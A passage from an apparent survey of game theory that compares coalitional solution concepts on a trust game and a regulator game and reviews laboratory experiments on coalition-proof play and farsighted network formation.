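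But open talks before the game are not enough to put the players in this position. Xue points out that if a stable agreement is not a Nash equilibrium, the players need either a binding contract or a way to make public moves and countermoves during the game. Trust-Return is not a Nash equilibrium, so the agreement would not hold if the players ended their talks and then played the original tree.

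The second translation therefore assumes that the plans take effect as they stand when the revisions stop. An escrow agent could arrange this by holding the money and both players' instructions, letting either player change the instructions, and carrying them out once neither wants to change them further. The players then need no contract with each other, but they do need somebody else to execute their plans.

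This translation fits a continuing relationship better than a single payment, since player 1 can stop trusting player 2 the next week. But player 2 receives a payoff in the meantime. Suppose player 2 keeps the money for one week, player 1 withdraws for the next, and both then return to cooperation. Player 2 gets 3 and then 1, instead of 2 in both weeks. If δ is the weight on each week relative to the week before, player 2's net gain is 1 − δ, which is positive whenever δ is below 1. A two-week withdrawal deters player 2 if δ is at least about 0.62, but both players would want to end it early. The LCS ignores the extra payoff from the first week because only final states count.

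Ray and Vohra's general model of coalition formation can represent both final and renegotiable agreements. An agreement is final if no coalition can leave the state it creates. They deliberately set enforcement aside and assume that coalitions can carry out the joint actions they agree on. For a cartel, they study how firms negotiate shares and what the others would do if one firm stayed out, but not how to stop members from secretly breaking the agreement. In the trust game, the only difficulty is whether player 2 will keep the agreement, so a theory that assumes agreements are carried out cannot be used to decide whether player 1 should hand over the money.

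### Granot and Hanany's infinite tree

Daniel Granot and Eran Hanany took a third approach in *Subgame perfect farsighted stability* (2016). According to Kimya, they represent the sequence of coalitional deviations as an infinite game tree and look for its subgame-perfect equilibria. Their solution, the subgame perfect consistent set, contains the states that such an equilibrium can support, subject to further conditions modelled on the internal and external stability of a stable set. They prove that a subgame perfect consistent set exists in finite games where play cannot cycle.

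They also found that this solution leads to efficiency in any strategic-form game with a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Kimya calls this surprising, and it is, because subgame perfection gives the inefficient outcome (1,1) in the trust game's extensive form. In strategic form, the trust game has the pure-strategy equilibrium (Not, Keep), so the theorem applies. It rules out (1,1) because both players prefer (2,2).

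The two results do not conflict, because Granot and Hanany apply subgame perfection to a different tree. In their tree, a deviation can always prompt another, whereas player 2's choice ends the original game. Requiring optimal choices at every step therefore leads to (1,1) only if player 1's move is also final.

Efficiency alone does not rule out either (2,2) or (0,3) in the trust game. Both are efficient, since player 2 would lose by moving away from (0,3). In the regulator game, Allow-Not is better than Ban-Not for the regulator and no worse for the other two players. Ban-Not is therefore inefficient if an improvement only has to help one player and hurt none, but efficient if an improvement has to help everyone.

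Kimya objects mainly that the method is complicated. Even if a group chooses only once from a list of outcomes, and one is best for everybody, the analyst must construct an infinite game to find the obvious answer. The method also counts payoffs only when play reaches a stable state, so it would miss what player 2 gains from keeping the money for a week.

### The results side by side

The table gives the outcomes that each concept allows in the two games.

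| Concept | Trust game | Regulator game |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Nash equilibrium | None | Allow-Buy-Low |
| CPNE | Not | Ban-Not or Allow-Buy-Low |
| PCPNE | Not | Ban-Not |
| ECB | Not | Ban-Not |
| Ismail's binding coalitions | Trust-Return | Allow-Buy-Low |
| LCS, decision points as states | Any ending | Any ending |
| LCS, revisable plans as states | Trust-Return | Allow-Buy-Low |

CPNE, unlike strong Nash equilibrium, allows players who deviate together to reconsider. As a result, neither the joint move to Trust-Return nor the plan to trade at the low price under the ban is a credible deviation.

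The trust game has no strong Nash equilibrium because player 2 can also gain by deviating alone from Trust-Return. Ismail lets the two players make a binding agreement at the start. If the pair values each outcome by the payoff of its worst-off member, Not is worth 1, Trust-Return 2 and Trust-Keep 0, so the pair chooses Trust-Return.

CPNE and PCPNE give different results in the regulator game because CPNE accepts an agreement on Allow-Buy-Low that depends on plans the later movers would not carry out after a ban. PCPNE and ECB require each player to choose the best available action after a ban too.

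Three rows of the table give Allow-Buy-Low as the only outcome, but for different reasons. Under strong Nash, the result depends on those empty plans. In Ismail's theory, the seller has made the buyer a binding promise. In the LCS with revisable plans, the seller can change its price, but the others can respond before the sale. A regulator should not treat this agreement as independent support for allowing the product, because the reasons apply in different situations. If the seller sets the price after an irreversible purchase and has made no binding promise, none of these reasons is a good one for lifting the ban.

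How far ahead players look matters most when they can keep revising their plans. Xue describes an earlier model by Greenberg in which any coalition can publicly object to a profile but can compare it only with the profile that immediately replaces it. In the trust game, player 2 replaces Trust-Return with Trust-Keep, player 1 replaces that with Not-Keep, and both players replace that with Trust-Return. No set of profiles is stable, because each profile in this cycle directly dominates exactly one of the others, and the fourth profile, Not-Return, dominates nothing. Foresight breaks the cycle because player 2 sees that switching to Keep leads back to Trust-Return.

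But foresight achieves little if later movers can choose badly, as happens under the LCS and the FSS when the states are the decision points. The concepts that combine foresight with optimal choices on the tree, such as ECB, give Not and Ban-Not.

The disagreement over binding coalitions is partly about which moves belong in the tree. In the regulator game, it is quite easy to construct an ordinary tree that reproduces Ismail's solution, although he doubts that anyone could construct such a tree without already knowing the solution. After a ban, the added moves allow the buyer to offer a contract that fixes the low price, and the seller to accept or refuse it. If the seller refuses, the buyer will not buy and the seller gets 1. The seller therefore accepts for a payoff of 2, and the buyer makes the offer because it brings 3 instead of 2. The regulator foresees a payoff of 1 from the ban and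 allows the product.

Ordinary backward induction thus gives Allow-Buy-Low once the contract is an available move. Ismail's doubt is stronger for games with many possible coalitions, where the modeler would also have to specify in the tree who can make offers and in what order.

### What follows from what

Some of these concepts are related in every game and others only under special conditions. For strategy profiles, the main results are these.

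- Every strong Nash equilibrium is a CPNE, and every CPNE is a Nash equilibrium.
- In a two-player game, the CPNEs are the Nash equilibria that are not strictly worse for both players than another Nash equilibrium.
- If repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves a single profile, that profile is coalition-proof in the sense of Moreno and Wooders (1996), who let coalitions use correlated plans.
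- In a two-player game without ties, every strong Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof for at least one of Xue's stable sets of paths. The converse is false, and with three or more players neither property implies the other.

On game trees, much depends on whether the game is finite and whether anyone faces a tie.

- Every PCPNE of a game with finitely many stages is subgame-perfect. In a finite game of perfect information where backward induction meets no ties, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is also the only PCPNE.
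- A PCPNE need not be a CPNE of the whole game, and a CPNE need not be a PCPNE. The twice-played game with a punishment that both players would cancel shows both.
- In a finite game of perfect information, the ECBs, the CECBs and the subgame-perfect equilibria are the same, even with ties. In an infinite one, every ECB is subgame-perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria are not ECBs.
- If Xue's conservative solution on a finite tree has at least one path from every decision point, its paths are exactly those of the subgame-perfect equilibria.
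- If all players like unfinished play less than any ending, and equally little at every decision point, the LCS and the only FSS of a finite tree both consist of all its endings.

For abstract games, the relations are as follows.

- Every FSS lies inside the LCS. The two are equal, and the FSS is unique, if direct and indirect dominance coincide and there is no infinite chain of direct dominance.
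- Every rational expectations farsighted stable set (REFS) lies inside the LCS, including those in which expectations depend on history.
- A set of states that all give the same payoffs is an FSS exactly when it is an REFS.
- Every ECB is a CECB. If no player is indifferent between two states and a coalition can make any move open to a smaller group within it, static ECBs support the same final states as the strong version of the REFS.
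- If no player is indifferent between two states, every ECB with discounted payoffs is an equilibrium process of coalition formation. The converse is false.

Kimya also proves that the bargaining procedure does not matter under one condition. A coalition is potent if its members can carry out some plan by themselves, no other plan can go ahead without at least one of them, and they either all prefer their plan to any given alternative or are all indifferent between the two. In a finite game without cycles that contains a potent coalition, the ECBs, the CECBs and the stationary subgame-perfect outcomes of Kimya's bargaining game are the same. On a game tree, once later play is settled, the player who moves next is always a potent coalition of one. This is why adding proposals and rejections at each decision point does not help the players in the trust game.

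When strategy profiles are the states, neither the set of Nash equilibria nor the LCS always contains the other. In the trust game, the LCS contains only (Trust, Return), which is not a Nash equilibrium, so it excludes the Nash equilibrium (Not, Keep).

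## What laboratory groups do

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by paying people to play small games for which the theories predict different outcomes. In the main experiment on coalition-proofness, players talk and then all choose once, at the same time. Most experiments on farsighted stability instead let players form and cut links in a network.

### Two allies and an opponent

In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) had 69 groups play the three-player pennies game for money. The players, called Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same figure, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise, White earned $15 and the other two earned nothing.

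Before choosing, the players typed messages for 15 minutes. Each pair had a private channel, and all three shared a public one. They stayed anonymous and played only once, so nobody could punish a broken promise later or offer a side payment.

Because the game has no CPNE, the coalition-proof prediction is the correlated agreement, in which Blue and Red share a coin toss.

| | Blue and Red match | Blue and Red win |
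|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria without randomising | 100% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium with randomising | 50% | 25% |
| Coalition-proof correlated agreement | 100% | 50% |
| Observed in 69 plays | 86% | 45% |

Blue and Red matched in 59 plays and won 31. Their win rate did not differ significantly from one half, but it was clearly higher than either Nash prediction. Moreno and Wooders also rejected the hypothesis that different groups played different Nash equilibria, even after allowing for mistakes.

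The transcripts suggest why ten pairs failed to match. In four pairs, one player proposed changing the figure at the last minute, and in three, one player chose a different figure from the one agreed. In the published transcript, Red wavers, insists on the circle, gets Blue's agreement and then chooses the square.

Practice helped Blue and Red match. Another 60 people played three times, with new partners each time. Blue and Red failed to match in 2 of the 20 first plays but only 1 of the 40 later ones. However, the pairs in those later plays chose the circle 28 times and the square 11 times, so White could have won more often by always choosing the square.

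This is good evidence that people who can talk privately will plan together. It does not show how much the talk contributed, because every group had the 15 minutes of chat. Blue and Red also had identical interests, so neither could gain by betraying the other. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people dismiss a joint plan that one of its members would want to break, which is the main difference between coalition-proofness and Aumann's stronger condition.

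### Short-sighted and farsighted networks

Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, designed two games in which the prediction depends on whether players look ahead. Seventy-two people played each game in groups of three, for 20 rounds of 30 seconds, with new groups every round. At any time, two players could form a link if both agreed, and either could cut it alone. Players earned points every second according to the links then in place.

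A network is myopically stable if nobody gains immediately by cutting a link and no pair gains immediately by forming one. The games differ only in their payoffs for two-link networks. The table leaves out the network with no links, which seldom occurred.

| Network | Game I payoffs | Still there a second later | Game II payoffs | Still there a second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 30, 30 and 6 | 68% | 30, 30 and 6 | 89% |
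| Two links | 32 in the middle, 17 at each end | 45% | 18 in the middle, 24 at each end | 52% |
| Three links | 22 each | 92% | 22 each | 79% |

In Game I, only the complete network, with all three links, is myopically stable. If there is one link, either linked player can raise their payoff from 30 to 32 by linking with the outsider. But the other two players, who now get 17 each, will then link with each other, and everyone will end up with 22. A farsighted player would therefore keep the single link. Both the farsighted stable set (FSS) and the largest consistent set (LCS) include the one-link networks as well as the complete network.

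In Game II, every concept predicts that one-link networks are stable, because 30 is the most anyone can get. The predictions differ for the complete network. A player who cuts a link there gets 24 instead of 22 and leaves another player in the middle with 18. The middle player can then get 30 by cutting either remaining link, and the player who made the first cut ends with 30 or 6, depending on which link is cut. The complete network is unstable under the FSS because the first player to cut could end with 30, but it stays in the LCS because that player could also end with 6.

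The myopically stable networks were the most durable in both games. But myopic stability cannot explain why one-link networks in Game I and complete networks in Game II were also significantly more likely than not to survive the next second, or why some lasted a whole round. The survival rate of one-link networks in Game I rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten, so some participants may have needed practice to see why they should keep a single link.

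The complete network's survival in Game II counts against the optimism built into the FSS, but it is weaker evidence for the pessimism built into the LCS. A player who thinks the middle player is equally likely to cut either link expects an average of 18 from cutting first, compared with 22 from staying, so even a player who isn't especially cautious has reason to stay. In fact, when play went from three links to two and then one, the player who cut first ended up in the remaining pair only 45% of the time.

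How accurate each theory is also depends on the threshold for calling a network stable. If a network only has to be significantly more likely than not to last another second, two cautious concepts identify exactly the stable networks. One is a variant of the LCS in which both players must strictly gain from a new link, and the other counts the payoffs players receive along the way. The ordinary LCS, applied to single links, wrongly includes the two-link networks in Game II. If the required survival rate is between 70% and 84%, myopic stability is the most accurate.

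Subgame perfection would not have helped to choose between these networks. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan show that in a version of the game with 30 rounds of simultaneous moves, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain any of the networks for at least 29 rounds.

### Moving before somebody else does

The FSS and the LCS do not account for the possibility that the current state may change even if a player does nothing. Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, tested whether people take this into account.

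In the experiment, 120 people played in groups of four, with four rounds per group. Each round started without links. On each turn, the computer chose one player, who could add or cut one of their own links without anyone else's consent. The players then voted on whether to stop, and the round ended if all four agreed. From turn 26 on, each turn also had a 20% chance of ending the round. Payment depended only on the final network.

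Each player got 20 in two separate pairs, 30 in a ring and 40 in the complete network. If one link was missing from the complete network, the two players not linked to each other got 50 each and the other two got 25 each.

Short-sighted players should stop at two separate pairs. Under indirect dominance, nobody would complete the network, because the payoff of the player who adds the last link falls from 50 to 40. But the players who get 25 in the unequal network have reason to break it up, and a player who gets 50 and expects this may do best to accept 40. Dekel proposes a solution that allows such pre-emptive moves. It predicts either the complete network or one with a single link missing, and only the complete network if players in the same position behave alike.

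The players agreed to stop in 114 of the 120 rounds, and 87% of those rounds ended with the complete network. Ten ended with a ring and two with separate pairs. The pattern was the same in each group's first round, so it did not depend on experience with the game.

The older farsighted concepts predict more than the ring, which Dekel takes to be their only prediction. A player in the ring can cut a link and expect the others, who then have at most 5 each, to rebuild the network until that player has 50. Each network with one missing link is therefore an FSS by itself. This does little to help the older concepts, though, because none of them allows a path from the empty network to the complete one, where most rounds ended.

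A simpler explanation is that people like equal shares, and the complete network gives everyone 40 as well as the largest total payoff. Dekel points out that players who had 50 voted to stop 74% of the time, so most of them did not seem to prefer 40 for everyone. This check is useful but covers only the players who were ahead. Anyone with 25 could refuse to stop, which made 40 each an obvious compromise. The result fits both pre-emptive reasoning and ordinary bargaining under a unanimity rule.

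### How many steps ahead?

*Limited farsightedness in network formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016) found evidence against both complete myopia and perfect farsightedness. Networks that were stable under either theory did not emerge if players who looked a limited number of steps ahead would want to leave them. When several networks were myopically stable, the number of steps players had to look ahead to sustain each one mattered more than its efficiency.

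In a working paper, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2013) estimated from individual choices that people looked about two steps ahead. *Myopic or Farsighted?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Kirchsteiger, Vannetelbosch and colleagues), was more favourable to perfect foresight, reporting support for farsighted stability and a strong rejection of myopia.

In *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, Mantovani (2012) reports that most participants across three experiments looked two to four steps ahead. One experiment used a race game, in which players take turns adding numbers and whoever reaches the target wins a prize. Mantovani added a smaller prize at an earlier number. Most people worked out how to win the small prize before the large one, which suggests that they reasoned backward from the furthest point they could see rather than from the end of the game.

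Dekel used a similar game to measure foresight before the network experiment. Two players take turns putting one, two or three tokens in a basket, and whoever adds the fifteenth wins. A player who brings the total to 11 can always win, and by the same reasoning so can a player who brings it to 7 or 3. Participants said how many tokens they would add at ten different totals. Based on a fitted line, an estimated 91% answered correctly when they could win at once, compared with 36% when they had to think three steps ahead.

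People with higher scores made slightly fewer short-sighted moves in the network game. Among players in the same position, the rate of short-sighted moves was about one percentage point lower for each additional correct answer. High scorers were also less willing to stop at a network when another would make everyone better off. Groups of high scorers settled two to seven turns sooner than mixed groups, but almost all groups reached the same final network.

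Theories can build in limited foresight. *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2014), for example, limits the chains that players consider to K steps. If two steps is a reasonable estimate of how far people look ahead, most could follow the trust game and the regulator game, but long chains of threats and counter-threats are less plausible descriptions of behaviour.

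### What the designs can separate

The experiments differ in what a group could do together and whether its members could change their minds.

| Experiment | Joint moves | Reversible moves | Main distinction tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno and Wooders | Private plans, then separate choices | No | Independent or coordinated play |
| Teteryatnikova and Tremewan | Pairs form links, but players cut them alone | Yes | Myopic, optimistic or cautious play |
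| Dekel | Only the unanimous decision to stop | Yes, until the round ends | Whether players make pre-emptive moves |

Neither network experiment lets a larger coalition move in one step, which matters for concepts such as the LCS. In the complete network of Game I or Game II, for example, two players would both gain by cutting out the third, but they have to do it one after the other, and the player who cuts first cannot be sure the second will follow.

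Whether people can undo a move also seems to affect how they play. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh ran a six-player network experiment in which links needed mutual consent. Participants departed from short-sighted play more often when they could reverse their actions. Results from these networks may therefore not apply to a payment that nobody can take back.

None of these experiments compares PCPNE with a farsighted concept on the same game tree. The trust game with chat beforehand would be a simple test. In one treatment, player 1's move would be final, and PCPNE predicts Not. In the other, both players could keep changing their instructions until neither wanted another change, and the LCS predicts Trust and Return. If people chose Trust and Return equally often in both treatments, the chance to respond to a change of plan could not explain their cooperation.
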